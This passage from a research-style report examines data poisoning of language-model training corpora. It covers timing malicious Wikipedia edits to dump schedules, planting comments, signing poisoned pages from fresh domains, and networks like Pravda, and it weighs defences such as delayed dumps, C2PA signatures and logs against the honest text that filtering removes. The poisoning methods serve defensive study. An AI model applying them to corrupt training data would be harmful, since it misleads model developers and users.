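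The 6.5% is a success rate per edit, so getting 250 altered articles into one dump would take almost 4,000 edits in about a day. Blocks and rate limits would probably stop a single person well before they reached that number. A handful of articles on one obscure subject is a more realistic target.

The same analysis of 35 other languages gave shares from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them, the share was higher than in English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when the software will reach each article. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. In English, Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

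An edit can reach users even if no model is trained on it. Indicator reports that adding 13 words to a Reddit or Wikipedia page led AI research agents to recommend products that do not exist.

### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can tell when the software will reach a particular article. An attacker then has to keep an edit in place for the whole period. If editors need Δ hours on average to undo a bad edit and the dump takes T hours, the share of articles protected from a randomly timed edit is

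1 − Δ / T

With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, this gives about 90%. The calculation assumes the attacker does not restore the edit after an editor removes it.

The other defence is to copy the articles, wait, and apply trusted editors' corrections from that period before releasing the dump. Other editors' changes are excluded because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. Editors would have undone 90% of the bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes, so the longer wait leaves a fifth as many in the dump. A day's delay matters little for a file released once or twice a month.

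Both defences depend on how well editors catch bad changes, so an attacker could choose articles that few people watch or a language with few moderators. Neither defence helps against a change that looks correct to a human reader.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their study. The foundation has since rebuilt its dumps, but apparently for other reasons. The best record is Phabricator, where its engineers track their work.

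In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish a new set of files and stop the mid-month release (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Attackers and honest users now get one dump a month instead of two. The new files come from a central table of page contents rather than the old dump process, and are meant to make the service more dependable (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*).

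None of this appears to include a random order or a waiting period. The schedule is still predictable, since Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* sets the full run for the 1st of the month. If the new software takes every article as it stood at one moment, that moment may be easier to predict than when the old software would reach a given article. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allowed the published files to lag the data by up to two days. That would be long enough for the one-day wait, if the software applied the corrections made during it.

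Wikimedia's new XML export files come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. The checksums show whether a download is intact, but not whether it contains a bad edit.

The old XML dumps also still exist. Wikimedia's download page marks them as deprecated, but an engineer wrote in the discussion of the January decision that there was no plan to remove the file of current articles, which is the part a corpus builder needs.

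Corpus builders can now avoid Wikipedia's public snapshot schedule and use a date that only they know, so attackers can't time their edits to it. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, lets customers request a snapshot when they choose, including one a month with a free account. It also offers a live stream of every change.

Developers could also apply the waiting period themselves, because Wikimedia publishes articles' full, timestamped edit histories. For example, a developer could take each article as it stood on 1 March, check the next few days' edits, and use an earlier version if an editor had undone the last change made before that date. This takes more processing than using the file of current articles, and no corpus builder appears to have described doing it.

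Wikimedia Enterprise includes the number of "citation needed" tags in each article's data, so a developer could leave out heavily tagged articles and keep the rest of the domain. A recent false statement that nobody has tagged would still get through.

### Cutting out what visitors wrote

Comments on other sites usually have no public edit history, but a developer can treat them differently from the article above them. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages whose forms accept text without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls.

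The simplest defence is to remove comments altogether. This would keep the articles and affect at most about 3.4% of crawled pages by the team's count. The extraction program has to recognise comments first. That should be easiest on WordPress sites, which made up 85% of the pages with comments in the appendix's count, and harder on sites with their own software.

Nobody appears to have measured what a corpus would lose without comments. Comments often correct or update the article. A reader's comment from 2019 may be the only sign that a flood destroyed a footbridge described in a 2014 walking guide. Comments under a programming tutorial may explain why the code no longer works. Comments also contain informal, argumentative writing that articles mostly lack.

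Visitors write nearly everything on a forum or question-and-answer site, so removing their text would leave only titles and menus. A developer could instead check the source, accepting visitors' text only from a list of discussion sites with active moderators. The list would favour large communities, and an attacker would presumably target the sites on it.

Comparing crawls would remove less text. Suppose a 2016 blog post has nine comments in Common Crawl's 2018 copy and ten in a copy from 2026. A developer could keep the post and the nine old comments and hold back only the new one. This method would also hold back the footbridge comment, at least until someone checked it. It doesn't work for a page that appears in only one crawl.

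Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms would also give less weight to the articles on them, although the site owners did nothing wrong. If 23% of pages with comments have open forms, this would affect about 0.8% of crawled pages. Many of these pages probably belong to small blogs, whose owners have less time to moderate comments than newspapers do.

Site owners can do more about poisoned comments than corpus developers can. They can require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and use tools that flag repetitive comments. Because so many sites run WordPress, stricter default settings there would reduce the number of pages open to comments from anyone across much of the web, and would also cut spam.

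Deciding whether to remove comments is harder for languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a noticeable share of the text in such a language. But removing comments would presumably also do more harm in these languages, since informal discussion may be a large part of what people write in them online.

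## Signed content and provenance metadata

Planted comments get past domain checks because a domain doesn't identify who wrote the text on its pages. A digital signature is tied to the text or picture itself, so a developer could in principle check who signed an item wherever the crawler found it.

### What a signature proves

A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then verify that somebody with the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. To identify the signer, the reader also needs a certificate, in which a certificate authority links the public key to a name.

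A signature doesn't prove that the content is true, that the signer means well, or that the signer wrote it. If a newspaper's server automatically signs every page it publishes, the newspaper's signature also covers any comment a stranger has planted under an article.

Most websites already have certificates for encrypted connections. A crawler can use these to confirm that it has reached the domain's current holder and that nobody altered the page in transit. But the page itself is not signed, so nobody can later use the certificate to check an archived copy.

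A hash check discards a picture that its own site has recompressed, whereas a signature check could keep it if the site signed the new file with its old key. Someone who bought the site's expired domain would not have that key. This works only if the dataset's makers recorded the original key. If they only ask for a certificate in the domain's name, the new owner can get one as easily as the old owner did.

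### What a Content Credential records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project launched in 2021, publishes the main standard for signing media. Its public name is Content Credentials. The May 2025 version of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes a signed record called a manifest. A camera that supports the standard would create one like this:

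| Part | What it contains | Example for a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | statements about the file | camera details, a thumbnail, a hash of the picture |
| Claim | a list of the assertions | the list for this photograph |
| Claim signature | a signature on the claim | made with the camera's key |
| Manifest | all of the above | embedded in the JPEG file |

If someone later crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program keeps the first manifest and adds another that records the crop. Later programs may remove some older statements, for example to protect privacy, but they have to note the removal. Under version 2.3 of C2PA, they may not remove the history of edits or the hash that ties a manifest to its content.

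The standard's validators check that the statements belong to the file, have the right form and have not changed, but by design they do not judge the content. Whether to trust the statements depends on the signer's identity. In the current system, trusted certificates go to hardware and software, so a trusted signature may identify a camera or an editing program but no person. In its security notes for an older version, C2PA accepts that the signer's identity may be a pseudonym or completely anonymous, which protects a dissident photographer but would also protect an attacker.

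### Credentials on copied and extracted text

An image's manifest is stored inside the file, but many programs strip it when they save a copy. The standard addresses this with a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark, either of which can help software find the lost manifest in an online store. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes is weaker evidence than an exact hash, for the same reason that perceptual hashes are.

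Support for text came much later. Earlier C2PA guidance listed text among the formats that cannot hold a manifest and suggested storing the manifest elsewhere. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3, which supports plain text documents. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a free code library, covers the three methods in version 2.4. The last column shows what would probably happen in a curation pipeline that extracts a page's running text.

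| Method | Where the manifest goes | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | after the last word of the text | may remain, but the hash may no longer match |
| Comment block | in a comment or at the top of a file | remains in source code that the pipeline keeps whole |
| Web page header | in the page's code, or in a separate file that the code links to | gone |

Invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but the signature covers the exact text the publisher signed, so the check can fail if the extraction program drops a caption or changes a line break. A developer would therefore have to check signatures on the raw pages in the crawl archive before extracting anything. If a page only links to its manifest, the developer also needs that file, which the crawler may not have fetched.

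People who work on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, have objected to the invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method represents each of the 256 possible values of a byte with a character meant for selecting variant forms of other characters. They consider this a violation of Unicode's rules but acknowledge that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters, about as many characters as an 800-word article contains in total. A pipeline that rejects pages with too many symbols might discard a page because of its signature.

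Constable and Hadley suspect that the urgency comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. If so, much of the first signed text on the web may be machine-written. That would help developers who want to exclude such text from training data, but it would make a signature weak evidence of a human author.

### What a signature requirement would remove

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed web pages, but their share of existing corpora is probably close to zero. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025 and Dolma 3's in December 2024, before the standard had a way to embed manifests in plain text. A few pages may have pointed to manifests stored elsewhere, but requiring a signature would have removed almost all of both corpora.

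Newer crawls are unlikely to contain many signed pages either. The tools are at an early stage, and writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a library for attaching manifests to web pages, is at version 0.1. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials, but this count includes organisations that sign only photos or video. If each organisation signed every page on one domain, about one in 5,600 of the domains in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl would be signed. Some members run platforms for many other sites, so the share could eventually be higher. A developer could measure the share by searching a crawl for the tags and characters that mark a manifest.

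Old pages will remain a problem because nobody can sign for an owner who has died or abandoned a site. Requiring signatures would also put pressure on people who have reasons not to identify themselves. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the coalition's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

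### Signing from a fresh domain

A signature requirement would stop few attackers. Within two days, an attacker could register a domain, create a key with free software and sign 300 poisoned pages. The signatures would all be valid, because the pages would not have changed since the key's holder signed them. A filter that requires only a valid signature would keep these pages and reject an unsigned flood report from a local news site.

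A stricter filter could accept only certificates from authorities on the C2PA Trust List. According to C2PA, a product that creates credentials must pass a technical and security evaluation to get such a certificate. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, warns customers that the free signing tools alone do not meet this standard. The stricter filter would therefore reject the key from Tuesday.

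However, the evaluation covers the product, not what its users publish. An attacker who wrote poisoned pages in an approved program would presumably get the same trusted signature as any other customer. C2PA (2025) also points out that its specifications do not determine how companies implement them, so signing services probably vary in how carefully they check their customers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that an interim list stopped accepting changes on 1 January 2026, but that content signed under its certificates while they were valid still counts under the older rules. A developer has to decide whether to accept these older signatures too.

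In the formula for the number of domains an attacker needs, a signature requirement therefore barely raises d, the share of the attacker's domains that a check removes. One key can sign pages on any number of domains. If an attacker reuses a key, investigators who find one site can use the key to find the others, but the attacker can avoid this by using a new key for each site, which is free unless the filter requires a trusted certificate.

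Signatures are more useful when the developer already knows the signer. If a newspaper has signed its articles for years and then moves to a new domain, signing with its old key shows that the publisher is the same, so a minimum domain age needn't exclude it. The key could also let the developer recognise the newspaper's articles on a mirror site. This amounts to an allowlist of keys instead of domains, and somebody would still have to decide which publishers belong on it.

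### The 2025 joint guidance

Government agencies have issued advice on these measures in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They mainly address organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and federal agencies. Their advice on web data follows the study by Carlini and colleagues closely and treats three kinds of dataset separately:

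| Dataset | Risk | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Published lists of links, such as LAION-2B | somebody buys an expired domain and replaces its content | publish a hash of every item, discard downloads that don't match, and regularly download the items again to look for changes |
| Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia | somebody makes a bad edit just before the snapshot | copy pages in random order, or hold back a snapshot until editors have reviewed it |
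| General web crawls | both, with no trusted original to compare against | accept only what many sites agree on |

The recommended defence against expired domains is to check the content rather than the domain's owner. The agencies call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", a criticism that would also apply to blocklists and reputation scores. They give no measurements to support this, and Carlini and colleagues, who had already called such judgements ad hoc, did not test any.

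They also recommend that curators remove or review changed items, but they don't estimate the work involved. In Conceptual Captions 3M, 1.8 million images had changed by 2023. At one second per image, one person would need about 500 hours to review them, or roughly three months of full-time work. LAION-2B-en has about 700 times as many entries as Conceptual Captions 3M.

The agencies recommend Content Credentials for tracking where media and other data came from, but warn that the metadata alone cannot show whether something is true. They also advise organisations to sign a dataset on arrival, store it in a database that only allows additions, and stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These steps protect data from later tampering, but a poisoned page already in the dataset would be signed and protected along with everything else.

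None of this is binding, and the press release, NSA (2025), describes the document as best practices and recommendations. The agencies write that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering training data. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Smaller groups that build open models from Common Crawl could hardly follow that advice and continue their work. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, objects that nobody can screen all incoming data for malicious and inaccurate material at the scale of the web. The advice is more practical for a government office that trains a small model on its own records.

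### Records kept by the collector

A collector can record where data came from without help from publishers. Common Crawl's index lists the address of each captured page, the time of the capture and a digest, which is a hash of the content the server returned. The index also gives the capture's position in the archive, so anyone can retrieve the capture. These records show what the crawler received, when, and from which address, but not who wrote it.

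Such records are most useful after somebody discovers a bad source. Suppose investigators report in October 2026 that a stranger re-registered a domain in March 2025 and filled it with poisoned pages. A developer could then:

1. look up every capture from the domain in the index;
2. set aside those from before March 2025, which belong to the previous owner;
3. search the rest of the archive for the digests of the later captures, to find exact copies on other domains;
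4. delete the matching documents from the corpus by address and capture time.

The third step misses any copy that differs by even one character, such as one with another site's menu around it. It also fails against a service that generates a new page for each request. The fourth step depends on the corpus keeping the original records. *Anti-AI in the Wild* could identify a Nepenthes page in FineWeb because the corpus had kept its capture time.

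The joint guidance also recommends storing each altered item as a new entry with a note of the change. If that note included the source's address, a developer could remove a bad domain's pages and any text a language model had derived from them.

Other standards describe whole datasets. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files, and can include their hashes. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published a standard set of fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Both help a buyer check what a supplier has delivered. But an entry that lists the source as "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages, so it does not help anyone find a bad domain among them.

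### The EU's list of domains

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, large companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement is mainly meant to help copyright holders, but outsiders can also use the lists to identify some of a model's sources.

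For a company that had scraped all 33.6 million domains in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, the list would have about 3.4 million names. The crawl captured an average of about 62 pages per domain. A domain with several hundred poisoned pages might therefore appear on the list, but if the poisoner spread the same pages over several hundred domains, those domains probably would not. The Pravda network's shared domain, with roughly 40,000 English articles in the archive, would almost certainly be listed. Journalists could then ask the company whether it had filtered those pages out.

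The list does not give the dates or addresses of individual pages, so outsiders can't use it to work out what a model learned from a domain. Only the company can do that, and only if it has kept more detailed records. The summary also comes out when the model is released, which is too late to prevent the training.

### Public logs of datasets

Hashes and domain lists are only as reliable as the people who publish them. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose public logs for datasets, modelled on the logs that record website certificates. A maintainer would enter each release in a log that allows additions but reveals any attempt to change or delete old entries. The user's software would compute the hash of its copy and look for it in the log. If someone broke into the maintainer's server and sent one laboratory an altered version, the hash of that version would be missing from the log or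 would appear as a release that nobody else had received.

Logging each address, caption and hash would also let outsiders look for wrong captions and expired links over time. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for download software, so that nobody can slip a malicious component to selected users. Some software already has this protection, such as Encypher's library, for which the Python package index lists an entry in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures. No large training dataset appears to have a comparable log.

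A log proves that everyone received the same dataset, but not that the dataset is clean.

### Agreement between independent sites

For general crawls, Carlini and colleagues and the joint guidance both suggest trusting only what many different websites agree on. Neither gives a minimum number of sites, and Carlini and colleagues note that any solution depends on how developers process the data before training.

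Requiring text to appear on multiple sites increases protection only in proportion to the number of sites required. In the best case for an attacker, five domains with 1,000 crawled pages each could supply 250 poisoned documents. If the developer accepts only text that appears on ten domains, the attacker needs fifty domains. At about $10 per registration, the cost rises from $50 to $500.

Honest publishers would lose far more, since most original writing appears on only one site. An agreement rule would mainly keep the repeated text that deduplication is meant to remove. Developers could instead compare the facts on differently worded pages, but they would have to run a language model on every page, and they would have nothing to compare on subjects that only one site covers.

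The rule also assumes that the sites are independent. The Pravda network published largely identical articles on well over a hundred domains, so a simple count would treat its propaganda as widely confirmed. A developer would first have to group sites that share an owner, using clues such as the common server and registration date that linked five of the network's sites. An attacker could avoid those clues by registering domains at different times and using different hosts, which would take more effort but little more money.

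## What exclusion has removed from training corpora

Nobody appears to have applied a strict source check to a whole corpus and published what was lost. Developers have, however, excluded text on a large scale to keep out offensive words, to respect publishers who object to AI training, and to keep dangerous biology out of training data. These exclusions were not designed to stop poisoning, and only the one for publishers selects pages by their source, but they are still the best available guide to what a developer loses by discarding honest pages in bulk.

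### The word list behind C4

C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The filtering removed every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the corpus with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed 7.6% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those that stayed. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed obscene word, so the filter removed them more often.

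The team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

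To see whose writing the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used an existing statistical model that associates words with American dialects. It was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data.

| Variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels describe the language of a page, not its author, and a model of tweets may misjudge longer texts. The rates also don't quite fit the document counts, because they average just over 6% rather than 7.6%. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 42% and 6%. In the final corpus, the model labeled 97.8% of documents as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word blocklists altogether.

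### Seven filters compared

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the ways of removing harmful content into eight groups. Only the report on Falcon, the model trained on RefinedWeb, appears under URL blocklists. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, appear under "not mentioned". Recent reports tend to disclose less than older ones, so outsiders often can't tell what a developer excluded.

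The researchers then tested seven filters, all of which judge text rather than its source. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. Software found the names of people in the text and matched them with a Wikidata-based database that records gender and origin and covers 10.8 million people, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The researchers divided the people into four groups, using "post-colonial" for origins in formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They calculated the share of mentions that each filter would remove.

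| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
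| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five filters aimed at harmful content affected one of the two groups of women most. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering systematically worsens the under-representation of women. The effect on the overall balance is small, however. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by the figures in the table, 21.2% after C4's word list. Some of the loss was also intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

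The two filters that look for good writing removed more mentions of men than of women. The stricter one would raise women's share of mentions to about 24.7%. Neither can replace a harm filter, because the Reddit-based filter kept 69.3% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, and the Wikipedia-based one kept over 90%.

The study probably understates the losses in a corpus like C4, because it counted flagged sentences, whereas C4's makers discarded the whole page. It also covers only people notable enough for Wikipedia, and it doesn't measure whose writing disappears. The researchers did not test a URL blocklist, so there is no comparable figure for source checks.

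### Publishers who opted out

Many large sites have excluded themselves since mid-2023 by using robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Longpre and others, which found that 5% of C4's tokens had become restricted within a year, a disproportionate number of them from the best-maintained and most important sources. According to Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), the audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

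Lawenda also cites a study of news sites with a robots.txt file, in which 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. Someone who plants poisoned pages wants crawlers to visit them. A developer who respects opt-outs therefore removes some reputable publishers but keeps the poisoned pages, which make up a slightly larger share of what remains. There are good legal and ethical reasons to respect opt-outs, but doing so doesn't protect against poisoning.

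Shop platforms and hosting companies sometimes opt their customers' sites out of AI training by default. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five countries and found that the share opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and host defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. On platforms that opted customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites were opted out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to turn the opt-out on themselves. One company's setting can therefore withdraw a large part of a country's online shops from AI training.

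### Training with and without the opted-out sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developers respect these refusals. They removed every page from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, that its site's robots.txt file closed to AI crawlers in January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

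| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Without opted-out pages | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The average scores are practically the same, but the tests are noisy enough that the experiment could have missed a small loss. On one test, the model trained without opted-out pages scored more than five points higher, which is probably noise. A separate test of factual knowledge did show a gap on facts stored in tables and lists, and on questions altered to mislead the model.

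The effect is small partly because other sites republish so much. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. Removing the newspaper's own pages and the other opted-out pages lowered this to 0.267%.

To test the effect on specialist knowledge, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, adding back the opted-out sites of one field at a time. Adding medical sites, such as WebMD and the journals of BioMed Central, raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites or sites on mathematics and science made no consistent difference.

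Two facts make this medical gap less certain. In a shorter version of the experiment, adding the medical sites lowered the first score slightly, from 57.4% to 57.0%. The medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so the amount of text may explain the difference as well as the subject does.

Small models are also poorly suited to detecting lost details. On multiple-choice questions drawn from *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the one trained without opted-out pages scored 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models remember more and could lose more.

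The Apertus project, run by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, used the same approach at full scale, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The team checked the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains with the most text, and applied the rules of January 2025 to pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. A domain's current owner could therefore cause a previous owner's pages to be removed, as with an undated blocklist.

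The developers report that the models match or beat other fully open models on multilingual tests, so Apertus shows that a large model can perform competitively without the opted-out pages. They did not train a second model with those pages, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by excluding them.

### A tenth of the data

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a larger removal, which the group carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers listed about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside such material and rejected any document containing two or more of them. This removed about 10% of the training data, including a good deal of harmless text.

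One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the filtering. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on about 1,200 questions on hazardous biology. Most of their scores on MMLU and three other general tests hardly changed. The strictest version, which filtered with a word list alone throughout training, did slightly worse on MMLU. A gentler version used only the word list in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which could restore harmless ones.

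EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is reasonable if the goal is to suppress one subject without damaging the rest. But the same experiment nearly erased a subject without changing the general scores, and the researchers detected the loss only because they tested for it. A filter that accidentally damaged another subject could also leave those scores unchanged.

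### How an average hides a loss

The arithmetic is simple. If a group of pages makes up a share w of a corpus and a filter removes a share r of that group, the overall removal rate is

R = Σ w × r

with the sum taken over all groups. For any single group, r can be as high as R / w. A filter that removes 1% of a corpus could therefore delete every page of any group that makes up less than 1%. Average test scores work the same way, with w as the group's share of the questions. If there are no questions in a language, losing all its text has no direct effect on the average.

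Documents in African American English make up 0.07% of C4, or about 256,000 pages. If the word list removed 42% of the original pages in that dialect, it removed about 185,000 of 440,000. Keeping those 185,000 pages would have lowered the overall removal rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Losses can be worse for a small language, because most of its pages may be on one site. For example, if a developer blocks a blogging platform after finding poisoned pages there, the corpus might lose little of its English text but most of its text in a small language whose speakers write mainly on that platform.

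| Language | Pages | On the platform | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60,000,000 | 600,000 | 1% |
| Other large languages | 39,900,000 | 399,000 | 1% |
| Small language | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,069,000 | 1.07% |

The developer sees an overall removal rate of 1.07%. It would have been 1.00% if the small language had lost 1% like the others, a difference too small to suggest a problem. The English test scores would not reveal the problem either.

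The block could even make the small language easier to poison. Suppose an attacker has another 250 pages of slanted claims in that language on a different site. Those pages would make up about 0.25% of the language's pages before the block and 0.83% after it. That share probably matters for slanted claims, unlike for simple backdoors.

The number of pages a developer can spare also differs by language. Fan and colleagues trained each of their from-scratch models on 100 billion tokens. Filtering made the corpus for one model 8% smaller, but it still held enough text to supply those tokens, so the model lost some variety in its training text but none of the amount. In a small language, a developer may use every available page, so each removal shrinks the training data. For this reason, Hernández-Cano and colleagues did no quality or toxicity filtering outside the 20 largest languages.

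In nine large languages, they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each language, which limits how much any one language loses. A fixed quota suits poisoning less well, because it would discard honest pages even in languages that nobody had attacked and might leave some poison in the others. For source checks, publishing the removal rate for each language and reviewing any rate far above the average would be more useful. In the example, this would flag the blogging platform at once.

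### Quality, representation and freshness

Of the harms exclusion can do, researchers most often measure the loss of a model's general quality, which seems small for English. Models with 1.5 and 6.9 billion parameters lost little quality when developers removed 8% to 10% of the text. A source check that removed a similar amount would probably do little harm too, unless the lost pages were concentrated in a field such as medicine. The experiments don't cover much larger losses, which some methods can cause. Checking hashes discarded 62% of the images still online in one dataset, and an allowlisted corpus of two trillion tokens is a fraction of what recent models train on.

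General tests barely detect changes in how people and languages are represented, so representation needs to be counted separately. Dodge and colleagues, and Stranisci and Hardmeier, counted what filters removed but didn't train any models, so their work doesn't show how much worse a model becomes for the people affected. It is also unclear whether source checks are fairer than word lists. A URL check ignores dialect, but people who write in a given dialect or language may be more likely to use free platforms or small sites with few links.

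There is least evidence on how exclusion affects a model's knowledge of recent events. Fan and colleagues found no loss on questions about changing facts after removing all the news publishers on their list. But one set of questions came from edits to Wikipedia articles and another from a site that checks political claims. Neither tests knowledge of the months before a model's release, when a minimum domain age would remove the most new sites.

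Opt-outs can make a corpus stale. Lawenda found that, among sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, the share that refuse Common Crawl's crawler ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Common Crawl's archive gets no new pages from sites that refuse its crawler, but it keeps their old ones. Unless the developer also applies the refusal to old crawls, the model learns a site's articles from 2021 and none from 2026.

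A model can get some missing knowledge while it is in use. When EleutherAI's researchers put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot that searches the web could make up for missing news in the same way, although a search can also return poisoned pages.
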